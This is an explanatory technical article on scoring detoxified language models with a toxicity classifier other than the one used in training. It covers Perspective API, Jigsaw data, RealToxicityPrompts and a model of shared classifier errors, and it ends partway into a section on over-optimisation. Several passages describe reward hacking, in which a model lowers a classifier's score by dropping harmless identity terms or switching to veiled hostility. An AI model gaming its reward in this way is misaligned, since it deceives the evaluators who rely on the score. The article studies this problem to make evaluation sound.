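# Evaluating detoxified language models with a toxicity classifier other than the one they were trained on

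## What does it mean to score a detoxified model with a second classifier?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. It learns to do this from web text, and it also learns the insults, slurs and threats in that text. Detoxification is any change to a language model, its data or its decoding (the procedure that picks each next token) that aims to make the output less toxic. One run of the standard test for whether such a change has worked can produce two and a half million short texts. Instead of reading them all, researchers usually run them through a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores each text, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely people are to call it toxic.

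Researchers often use toxicity classifiers to detoxify language models as well as to evaluate them. If they use the same classifier for both, a good score is hard to interpret, so some evaluate with a different one.

### What the score measures

This research has usually used Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack, but work on language models mostly uses only the toxicity score. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

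The definition comes from comment moderation. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) points out that it centres on readers leaving a comment thread, and that Jigsaw intended the scores to help human moderators and give commenters feedback. Text from a language model is not part of a comment thread, and often there is no discussion for anyone to leave. Researchers adopted the definition anyway. Users of the API cannot change it, and keeping it makes their scores comparable with earlier ones.

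Jigsaw's raters read a comment and label it "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The classifier learns to predict these human ratings, so a higher score means more certainty that a text is toxic, not more severe toxicity. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) stress in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scored 0.7 need not be worse than one scored 0.5.

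A Perspective score of 0.7 does not mean that ordinary text has a 70% chance of being toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not. In one large collection of news comments that Jigsaw had rated, only 8% were toxic. By Bayes' rule, a score of 0.7 that is exactly right for an even split would correspond to a chance of about 17% in that collection. This matters little when comparing two models on the same prompts, but it matters a good deal if someone reads the score as a rate of harm.

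### Three ways a classifier enters detoxification

In reinforcement learning, the classifier supplies the reward. The model writes continuations, the classifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward text becomes more likely. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) has the plainest version. For a whole output y,

reward(y) = 1 − Perspective(y)

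so an output at 0.9 earns 0.1 and an output at 0.05 earns 0.95. The same paper also tries a reward for each sentence, namely the score of the text before the sentence minus the score of the text with the sentence added. A sentence that pushes the running score from 0.2 to 0.6 earns −0.4.

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) sort the model's own outputs into five bins by Perspective score, train the model to associate each bin with a marker, and then have it generate text using the marker for the least toxic bin. A penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the writing fluent. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* uses an open hate speech classifier instead of Perspective, and takes the classifier's raw output for the label "neutral" as the reward.

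Developers can also use a classifier earlier, to filter training data. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind scored a large web corpus with Perspective, removed every document that scored above a threshold, and trained new models on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. The classifier affects the model by determining which documents it trains on, and never scores the model's own writing during training.

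Finally, a classifier can be used at decoding, without changing the model's weights. Some methods guide generation token by token. PPLM applies a small classifier to the model's internal activations and shifts them in the direction that lowers predicted toxicity. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a small reward model to rate candidate next tokens and favors those with better ratings. A cruder method scores the finished text for toxicity and discards it if the score is too high.

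In all these cases, the training scorer is the classifier whose scores reward, filter or steer the model, even if the language model gets no further training, as with a decoding filter. Perspective has often been the training scorer as well as the standard grader. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and counted 29 that filter pre-training data with it and 61 that evaluate language models with it.

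### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, which became the standard benchmark for this evaluation. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare in a random sample, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first halves as prompts. Of the roughly 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 score as toxic themselves. The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation, and Perspective scores the continuations.

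Two numbers summarise the result. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5. The table shows invented scores for four prompts, with five continuations each instead of 25.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest | Any above 0.5? |
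|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.22, 0.71, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.71 | yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.31, 0.12, 0.44, 0.09 | 0.44 | no |
| C | 0.62, 0.18, 0.90, 0.55, 0.27 | 0.90 | yes |
| D | 0.03, 0.07, 0.11, 0.06, 0.15 | 0.15 | no |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.71 + 0.44 + 0.90 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.55. Toxicity probability is 2 / 4 = 0.5. Both metrics depend heavily on the worst output for each prompt; the average of all twenty scores is only 0.26. If detoxification lowers the score of the worst continuation of prompt A from 0.71 to 0.49 and changes nothing else, toxicity probability halves to 0.25, while expected maximum toxicity falls only from 0.55 to about 0.50. A small change in score near the threshold can therefore look like a large improvement.

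Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. The toxicity probability means that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for nearly half of these prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) still uses Perspective to score continuations of the benchmark's prompts, for newer models such as Llama 3.1-8B. Because Jigsaw changes the model behind the API from time to time, all the earlier methods had to be rerun for a fair comparison.

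### Why the training scorer makes a poor judge

Quark used Perspective both as the reward in training and to score the trained model. On non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 for the original GPT-2 to 0.196, and toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.035. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* rescored other methods' outputs with the mid-2023 version of the API but kept Quark's published figures, because training with the changed API would have produced a different model.

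A fall of that size may mean that the model has become less toxic, or that its text has changed in ways that the classifier scores wrongly. Suppose an invented prompt reads "At dinner my cousin told us that". If the original model continues with "we were all idiots" and the detoxified model with "his train was late", the lower score is justified because the insult is gone. If the original continues with "he is a gay man" and the detoxified model with "he is a tall man", the score may also fall, although neither sentence is rude. This can happen without any intent to fool the classifier, because training favours whatever raises the reward, including dropping a harmless word that the classifier penalises.

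The second half of that example is based on a documented error. Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective on simple template sentences and measured how often a harmless sentence that mentions a given group scores below a toxic sentence from the rest of the set. For a good classifier, this fraction should be close to 1, while random scoring would give 0.5. The first version of Perspective reached 0.57 for sentences with "gay" and 0.43 for sentences with "homosexual". After Jigsaw added training data to correct the problem, a later version reached 0.84 and 0.91.

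The error persisted in model output. Perspective scored some continuations from Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model above 0.5, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". Lowering that model's score further would partly mean reducing mentions of gay people. Welbl and colleagues, who had also collected human ratings, doubted that further reductions would make the text less toxic to human readers.

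Classifiers also fail to flag some toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which relies on background knowledge and uses no slurs. They also cite a Hindi term of abuse that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model that replaced open insults with insinuation would score better even though its output was still hostile.

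The training scorer cannot distinguish these cases from a real improvement, because its score falls in all of them. Hartmann and colleagues call this practice circular evaluation. They argue that when the same tool filters the data and grades the model, the grades appear to confirm errors introduced by the filtering. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their own models inherit Perspective's biases and limitations, and they added a comparison by human raters as a check.

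### The held-out scorer

Human raters are slow and expensive, and reading toxic text is unpleasant. It is cheaper to grade the detoxified model with a held-out scorer, a classifier that was not used in the detoxification. Whether a classifier is held out depends on the experiment, so Perspective is the training scorer in Quark but can be the held-out scorer in another experiment.

Welbl and colleagues used different classifiers to filter their model's outputs and to evaluate them. Their filter draws up to four continuations and stops at the first that scores below 0.01 for toxicity; if none does, it returns the lowest-scoring one. "To avoid using Perspective API for both filtering and evaluation," they trained a separate classifier, based on BERT, a neural network for processing text, to score the continuations. With BERT as the training scorer and Perspective as the held-out one, the drop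 in toxicity that Perspective measured could not have come from a model fitted to Perspective's own scores.

They did not apply the rule throughout. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. This is a sound way to get a low score, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Several of their models combine this filter with the BERT filter, so Perspective is not held out for those models, even though BERT does the final filtering. Readers therefore need to check which classifiers were used to produce each model in a results table, not just which ones each paper used.

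*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) rewards a model with one hate speech classifier and grades it with another, explaining that the toxicity curve is then not the signal that training optimised. The second classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, was built for Danish, while the prompts are English. It may well be independent of the reward classifier, but a held-out classifier also has to recognise toxicity in the text it scores.

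Welbl and colleagues' BERT classifier may be too similar to Perspective to provide an independent check. It classifies English comments well enough, with 96.8% accuracy on held-back data, although labelling every comment harmless would score about 92%. But Welbl and colleagues trained it on Civil Comments, a set of about 1.8 million comments from a defunct commenting plugin for news sites. Jigsaw released that dataset and ran a public competition on it. Borkan and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, had the comments rated under the same guidelines that Jigsaw published for Perspective, which was itself trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

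The two classifiers are thus different models, but the people who rated text for them followed the same instructions and rated much the same kind of writing. If both classifiers had learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a filter built on one would remove the word, and the other would score the result as less toxic. Scoring with the second classifier would therefore not reveal a mistake that both make on the same text.

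Scoring with a second classifier leaves two questions open. The first is how much of a model's improvement on the classifier it was trained on also appears on a held-out one. The second is whether, when both classifiers derive from Jigsaw's ratings, the second is independent enough for its agreement to count as evidence.

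## Which classifiers train and score these models, and what were they built from?

How much a second classifier can disagree with the first depends on the data used to train each one. Detoxification research relies heavily on a single source, Jigsaw, which built Perspective API and released the public datasets used to train the best-known open alternatives.

### Perspective API and the Jigsaw datasets

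Jigsaw's published definition says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters require only one of the two. A rater can therefore mark crude banter between friends as toxic, even though it drives nobody away and so falls outside the definition. Because the classifier is trained on these ratings, it learns the broader concept.

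"Perspective API" is also the name of a series of models. The current generation, which Lees and colleagues at Google described in 2022, is a multilingual neural network that reads text character by character. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it was trained on 38 million records and covers 18 languages. Jigsaw retrains it without publishing version numbers, and retraining can change its scores substantially. Hartmann and colleagues cite work from 2023 that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. They also cite evidence that the API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. A 20-token continuation fits well within that limit, but most of a chatbot's long answer would go unscored.

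Jigsaw also released rated comments for three competitions on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the best predictive model. The 2018 data are comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with yes-or-no labels for toxicity and for five narrower categories such as threat and identity hate. The 2019 data are Civil Comments. For 2020, Jigsaw reused English comments from both datasets as training data and tested the entrants' models on comments in other languages.

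Several detoxification methods were trained on the 2019 set, which gives the fraction of raters who called each of its 1,804,874 comments toxic. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, which gave 144,334 toxic comments, and as non-toxic only if no rater did, which gave 1,264,764. This leaves out almost 396,000 comments, more than a fifth of the set, that some raters but fewer than half called toxic. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, instead trained their model to predict the fraction itself, including for these disputed comments. Two classifiers built from the same set may therefore score disputed texts differently.

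Unitary trained one main Detoxify model for each competition. The original model, toxic-bert, was trained on the Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" model on Civil Comments, and the multilingual model on the 2020 data, in seven languages. If a paper names only "Detoxify", readers can't tell which model it used. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of what toxicity is. According to Detoxify's documentation, the models score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

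The research group s-nlp merged the English comments from all three competitions, about two million in total, to train a toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The group uses it in ParaDetox, a project on rewriting toxic sentences politely. The BERT classifier that Faal and colleagues used as a reward and Welbl and colleagues' output filter were both trained on Civil Comments alone.

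### Classifiers from other sources

ToxiGen used GPT-3 to write statements about 13 minority groups, mostly without slurs, and labelled each one by whether its prompt was hateful or neutral. People then checked a sample. The statements were used to fine-tune two existing classifiers. One was HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from communities that Reddit had banned. The other was a RoBERTa model already trained on rated tweets.

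Developers trained Meta's Dynabench hate speech classifier over four rounds. In each round, annotators wrote sentences to fool the current classifier, and the developers retrained it on those sentences. They trained the first version on older public datasets of hateful and toxic text, so the classifier's training data may still include some older comments. Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial uses this classifier as its reward model.

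OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts text into thirteen categories. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI can replace the model without changing the name users call it by, much as Jigsaw does with Perspective. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models tuned to detect whether a text breaks a written policy. The policy is part of the input, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition instead of the developer.

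| Classifier | Texts it learned from | What counts as positive, and who decided | Base model | Jigsaw data or labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other sites | Rude, or likely to drive people away; Jigsaw's raters | Multilingual character-level transformer | Yes |
| Detoxify original (toxic-bert) | Wikipedia comments (2018) | Toxic, yes or no; Jigsaw's raters | BERT | Yes |
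| Detoxify unbiased | Civil Comments (2019) | Share of Jigsaw's raters who said toxic | RoBERTa | Yes |
| Detoxify multilingual | Comments from the 2020 competition | Toxic, yes or no; Jigsaw's raters | XLM-RoBERTa | Yes |
| s-nlp's RoBERTa classifier | English comments from all three competitions | Toxic, yes or no; Jigsaw's raters | RoBERTa | Yes |
| BERT classifiers for Civil Comments | Civil Comments (2019) | Usually, at least half of the raters said toxic | BERT | Yes |
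| ToxiGen HateBERT | GPT-3's statements about 13 groups | Statement from a hateful prompt; people checked a sample | BERT with extra training on banned Reddit communities | No |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | GPT-3's statements about 13 groups | Statement from a hateful prompt; people checked a sample | RoBERTa, first tuned on rated tweets | No |
| Dynabench hate speech classifier | Sentences written to fool earlier versions, plus older public datasets | Hate against a group; trained annotators | RoBERTa | Not in the new sentences; possibly in the older data |
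| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Not public | Any of thirteen categories; OpenAI | GPT-4o at its 2024 launch | Unknown |
| Llama Guard | Prompts and responses, many from attempts to provoke harmful answers | Breach of a written policy; Meta's annotators | Llama | None reported |
| ShieldGemma | Mostly machine-written prompts and responses | Breach of a written policy; human raters | Gemma 2 | None reported |

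The last column is not enough to choose the best second scorer, because the classifiers built without Jigsaw data mostly detect something other than rudeness, such as hate against a group or a breach of policy. If one of them shows a smaller improvement than Perspective does, the gap may reflect an error in Perspective's scores or just a difference in what the two classifiers measure.

### One classifier trains and scores

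The simplest arrangement uses Perspective API for both training and scoring. In Quark, Lu and colleagues used its scores as the reward for training GPT-2 on 85,000 of the benchmark's prompts, then used it to score the trained model on 10,000 others. They also scored the model on story-writing prompts from a different dataset. The new prompts test whether the drop in toxicity scores holds outside the training prompts, but not whether it holds under another classifier.

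Scoring models with the classifier that trained them does less harm when every model in the comparison was trained on rewards from that classifier. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* reports the highest Perspective toxicity score among four outputs for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The original GPT-2 scored 0.192, a model with one reward for the whole text scored 0.130, and a model with a reward for each sentence scored 0.081. Perspective supplied both rewards, so the gap between the two trained models is good evidence that sentence-level rewards work better for detoxification. The same table lists the decoding methods GeDi at 0.154 and DExperts at 0.136. Neither optimises Perspective's score directly, which may partly explain why they score worse than the two trained models.

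*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) adds a second reward to the one based on Perspective. The model being trained receives the same whole-text Perspective reward at the end of each output as in the fine-grained study. A critic, either GPT-3.5 or the same Llama 2 model that is being trained, also identifies the toxic parts of the output, and the tokens in those parts receive a separate reward at half the weight. The critic is meant to speed up learning, but the goal is still to improve Perspective's score, which is also used in the final evaluation.

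In one run, the model learned from the critic alone and did better on Perspective's score than a model trained on Perspective's reward without a critic. This comes close to a held-out test, because Perspective no longer supplied the reward. But the separation may be incomplete, because the method allows the critic to be given Perspective's score before it comments, to keep its comments consistent with the score.

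### Jigsaw ratings train, Perspective API scores

A second group of studies formally holds out Perspective but trains the reward or guide model on Jigsaw's public data. DExperts, a decoding method from 2021, trains one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. It then favours tokens that are more likely under the non-toxic model than under the toxic one. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and other studies still use DExperts as a baseline. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* trains a single reward model to predict the ratings in Jigsaw's data.

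Troshin and colleagues follow both methods in using the 2019 data. They write guided decoding as

new score of a token = language model's score + β × predicted reward

where β sets how strongly the guide intervenes. A small GPT-2 steers a large one, and a small Llama-style model steers Llama 2. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* has to process every candidate token separately, while their version rates all of them in one pass. They trained one variant on the ratings and another to copy the scores of the reward model released with *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. What the copy counts as toxic is thus third-hand: it came from Jigsaw's raters by way of an earlier model. Perspective then graded the output.

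Faal and colleagues fit the same description. They trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning with their BERT classifier as the reward, and measured the result with Perspective. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity over 20 continuations fell from 0.642 to 0.174, and toxicity probability fell from 0.700 to 0.04. They also trained their classifier to predict which gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation a comment mentions, to teach it the difference between naming a group and insulting one. If that worked, it would make different errors from a plain classifier trained on the same comments.

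As with Welbl and colleagues' BERT filter, the language model cannot have learned Perspective's own quirks from its scores, but a bias in the Jigsaw raters' labels could have affected both the training reward and the evaluation score.

Sources disagree about where DExperts got its training labels. Hartmann and colleagues list it among methods that took their labels from Perspective's scores, which would mean that Perspective is being used to evaluate a method trained on its own output. Troshin and colleagues say they follow DExperts in using the competition data, which people labelled. Their account is more likely to be correct because they reused the DExperts set-up.

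### A second scorer in the appendix

Some papers choose one main scorer and report another in an appendix. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, first make a deliberately toxic copy of GPT-2 by training it on hate speech. They then generate text that is likely under the original model and unlikely under the toxic copy, using the score

s(x) = log p_original(x) − log p_toxic(x)

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.02 under the original model and 0.08 under the toxic copy. Its score is the logarithm of 0.25, about −1.4, so the procedure avoids it. A word with the same probability under both models has a score of 0. The resulting text is then used to train other models, such as Llama 2. The main text reports Detoxify scores for the outputs, and the appendix reports Perspective scores.

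*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* does the reverse, using Perspective as the main scorer and Detoxify in the appendix. Its method, TIDE, makes small random changes to the numerical form in which the model receives the prompt, and checks how each change affects Perspective's score for the continuation. It then moves the prompt in the direction that lowers the score, stopping once the score is below 0.5. Perspective is therefore both the scorer TIDE optimises against and the main grader. The paper acknowledges that TIDE has access to the "ground-truth oracle" while it optimises.

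TIDE's stopping rule affects how it compares with DeStein, an older steering method that produced less fluent text. On 1,199 especially difficult prompts, the average highest toxicity of GPT-2's continuations was lower with DeStein (0.116) than with TIDE (0.156). But at least one continuation scored above 0.5, TIDE's stopping threshold, for 6.2% of prompts with DeStein and only 0.3% with TIDE.

Authors add a second scorer for different reasons. The TIDE paper includes Detoxify to show that its method does not depend on the choice of toxicity measure, which is the purpose of a held-out scorer. Troshin and colleagues rescored their models with an open classifier in an appendix because they were concerned that Perspective changes over time. A fixed classifier solves that problem whether or not it is independent of the training data.

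### Detoxify as the only scorer

Several papers from 2026 rely on Detoxify for their main results, but readers can tell little about how strict the test was from the classifier's name alone.

Shao and colleagues clean the training data instead of the model. A language model rewrites each hateful text several times, and a formula picks the version to keep:

score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

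Detoxify supplies the toxicity term in the score used to choose rewrites. Suppose λ is 0.5 and one rewrite has a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90, for a total of 0.80. A blander rewrite with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.75 totals 0.85, so it is chosen instead. After training on the chosen texts, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability, also measured with Detoxify, fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The paper compares this result with those of UniDetox and DExperts, neither of which used Detoxify to choose its training text. Some of the improvement surely comes from the rewriting itself, which involves other components, but the comparison favours the method that chose its training text with the same classifier used for evaluation.

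Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, use one classifier for training and another, Detoxify, to grade the resulting text. They take 2,000 prompts with a toxicity above 0.5 in RealToxicityPrompts and let the model continue them. To find which words make a continuation toxic, they remove one token at a time and check how far the training classifier's score drops. They then look for the directions in the model's internal activations that most affect these tokens, and dampen those directions during generation.

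The study uses three classifiers for different purposes, but all of them learned from Jigsaw's ratings, so they are not fully independent. The ParaDetox classifier from s-nlp, which finds the toxic tokens, learned from the same three competitions as the Detoxify family. Perspective produced the RealToxicityPrompts toxicity scores used to choose the prompts.

*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GLOSS, which detoxifies a model without using a classifier. GLOSS compares the model's activations on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracts the directions in which the activations differ. It finds the words each direction promotes, ranks the directions by how many of those words are on a list of bad words, and removes the top-ranking directions from the model's weights. Detoxify's average score for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.469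 to 0.214. The paper's preliminary analysis uses a probe trained on Jigsaw data, but GLOSS does not.

Detoxify is held out here, but it suits GLOSS unusually well because GLOSS looks for directions that produce swear words and Detoxify, according to its documentation, scores swearing as toxic whatever the intent. A model that stopped swearing but still produced contemptuous text could therefore improve its score a lot. Duan and colleagues say that another signal, such as classifier scores or indicators of implicit bias, could replace the word list. That version would make it easier to tell how much of the improvement comes from reduced profanity.

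### Scorers of a different descent

The most independent design takes its training signal and its scores from different sources, and UniDetox comes close to this. Its toxic model was trained on 25,150 examples from the Dynabench hate speech dataset, for which trained annotators labelled sentences written to fool a classifier. The classifiers used for scoring, Detoxify and Perspective, were trained on ordinary comments judged by Jigsaw's raters. A habit of those raters could still distort the scores, but it had no obvious way to affect the training signal.

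In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) use the language model itself to detect its own toxic outputs. The model reviews its outputs to compile a list of warning words, then pauses whenever it writes one of them and rewrites the sentence if it classifies that sentence as toxic. They then train the model to prefer the rewrites to the toxic originals. Perspective, which was not used in any of these steps, scored 39.5% of outputs from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct as toxic before the training and 20.0% after it.

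The same paper compares self-correction with CMD, an earlier method that uses Perspective's scores to build its training data. On a smaller Llama model, CMD cut the share of toxic outputs from 26.8% to 14.4%, and self-correction cut it to 11.4%. Perspective also scored these outputs, which would have favored CMD, so self-correction's better result is more convincing than the usual comparison. It is hard to establish that self-correction is independent of Jigsaw, though, because a model like Llama learns what people call toxic from a vast body of text that Meta has not published and that could include public comment datasets.

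Neither example pairs two toxicity classifiers built from different sources. Both studies avoid the problem by training without a conventional toxicity classifier. *Dr. Post-Training* comes closer because it uses two hate speech classifiers, but its grader was built for Danish. Nobody has counted how often researchers use each arrangement.

### How often Perspective API plays each part

The nearest thing to a count is the survey by Hartmann and colleagues. They searched three databases of academic literature, checked the full text of 397 papers, and followed citations to a few more. They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective:

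| Main use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in research on toxicity detection | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement in social science | 50 |
| Filtering of pre-training data | 29 |
| Critique of the tool itself | 18 |

Each paper appears in only one row, so the table does not show how many papers both filter and evaluate with Perspective. Welbl and colleagues did both, but the survey gives them as an example of filtering. The survey also understates Jigsaw's reach because it excluded 168 papers that did not use the API, most of which had used Jigsaw's competition data.

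Hartmann and colleagues argue that these uses form a loop. Researchers took Perspective's scores as labels for new datasets and methods. They then used Perspective to evaluate the models trained on those labels, either directly or through benchmarks it had labelled, and finally to grade the language models built from this material. Developers also removed text from training data when Perspective flagged it, including harmless text in African-American English and harmless text by or about gay and transgender people. A language model that has seen little of this writing will produce less of it, and its toxicity score will improve because Perspective would have scored some of that writing as toxic.

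They conclude from this that no tool should both label training data and grade the models built from it. They explain how errors could survive but do not measure how many did, and they describe their evidence for the loop as qualitative, leaving its size to later work.

Scoring RealToxicityPrompts continuations with Detoxify or another classifier removes Perspective from the final step but not from the earlier ones, because Perspective helped to select the prompts. If Perspective missed a kind of veiled hostility when it scored the original sentences, few of the "toxic" prompts will contain it, and the second classifier will have few chances to detect it.

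## What can an improvement on a second classifier show?

A second classifier can expose the training scorer's mistakes only if it does not share them. A small mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Its scores can take any value, whereas published toxicity scores run from 0 to 1.

### A model with a shared error

Suppose the training scorer gives each text the score

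s1 = t + c + e1

where t is the text's true toxicity, c is an error common to all classifiers of the same descent, and e1 is an error peculiar to this classifier. A penalty on the word "gay" that several classifiers learned from the same comments belongs in c. If one network misjudges a word only because of the random numbers it started from, the error belongs in e1.

Two held-out scorers are available. One is related to the training scorer and the other is not:

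s2 = t + c + e2

s3 = t + e3

All the parts are independent of each other, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) across the original language model's outputs.

Training lowers the average of s1, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it began. The penalty is usually a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. Multiplying each text's original probability by exp(−s1/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the best trade-off. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this reweighting as an idealised version of reinforcement learning.

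Multiplying a bell curve by exp(−s1/β) slides it down by Var(s1)/β and leaves its width unchanged. Any other quantity v follows along a straight line, moving Cov(v, s1)/Var(s1) for each unit that s1 moves. The average of v therefore changes by

−Cov(v, s1)/β

The weight β cancels when one such change is divided by another. On the related scorer, the share of the training scorer's improvement that appears is

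(Var(t) + Var(c)) / Var(s1)

and on the unrelated scorer, as in true toxicity, it is

Var(t) / Var(s1)

Let the variances of t, c and e1 be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let β be 1.

| Quantity | Covariance with s1 | Fall in the average | Share of the training scorer's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scorer, s1 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Related scorer, s2 | 0.5 + 0.3 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Unrelated scorer, s3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
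| True toxicity, t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Half of the improvement is real. The improvement measured by the related scorer excludes the 20% that came from errors unique to the training scorer, but it still includes the 30% that came from errors the two scorers share.

The held-out scorers' own errors, e2 and e3, do not appear in the formulas, so a noisy held-out scorer is still right on average. It just takes more outputs to get a stable estimate. In this model, a mediocre classifier whose errors are unrelated to the training classifier's is a better check than an excellent one that shares those errors.

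The same shares apply to a filter that keeps the lowest-scoring of several continuations, because it also selects only on s1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the formula for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting on the proxy improves the true reward by a fraction of the proxy's improvement, and that fraction is the true reward's share of the proxy's variance.

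### What agreement between two scorers leaves open

A researcher who has only s1 and s2 cannot tell how much of the 80% is real. The scores would follow the same pattern if t had a variance of 0.8 and there were no shared error, in which case all of the 80% would be real. They would also follow it if t had no variance and c had a variance of 0.8, in which case none of it would be real.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any quantity to the true quality of each text and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. The scores of related classifiers therefore cannot alone reveal an error they all share, no matter how many classifiers agree. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human ratings, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

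The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) follows a common practice in measuring over-optimisation as the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a held-out one's score. In the worked example, the training scorer overstates the true improvement by 0.5. The gap would be 0.5 with the unrelated scorer but only 0.2 with the related one.

Using an unrelated classifier can also make the shared error look larger than it is. If a researcher subtracts s3 from both s1 and s2, both differences contain −e3, so their covariance is Var(c) + Var(e3) rather than Var(c) alone. With a variance of 0.4 for e3, the shared error would appear to be 0.7 instead of 0.3. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to subtract a different independent scorer from each, which removes the excess if those two scorers' errors are unrelated.

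A good second classifier may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Scoring toxicity is more like scoring the open-ended prompts, since there is no answer key.

### Why a small improvement need not mean overfitting

The model assumes that the unrelated scorer measures the same toxicity as the training scorer, but most classifiers built without Jigsaw data do not. Suppose true toxicity is the sum of rudeness, with a variance of 0.4, and hostility to groups, with a variance of 0.1. An unrelated scorer that detects only the hostility would show 10% of the training scorer's improvement, although 50% of that improvement is real. Of the 90 percentage points it does not show, 40 are a real reduction in rudeness, which it does not measure.

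Bounded scales can have a similar effect. If a classifier already scores most of the original model's outputs at 0.02, those scores can hardly fall any further. Classifiers also spread their scores differently, so a 0.1 drop on one is not equivalent to a 0.1 drop on another.

The formula suggests a partial test of whether training has changed the relationship between the two classifiers' scores. The predicted share, Cov(v, s1)/Var(s1), is the slope of a straight line fitted to both classifiers' scores on the original model's outputs, so researchers can calculate it before any training. If the held-out score later falls by about that share of the drop in the training classifier's score, the relationship still holds. If it falls by much less, the model is probably now producing text for which the relationship no longer holds. The test works even when the classifiers measure different things,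 but it cannot detect errors they share, because the slope already includes them.

### When the reward improves and the text gets worse

In the linear model, true toxicity falls by half as much as the training score however far the training goes, so more training always helps. Real reward models can do worse.

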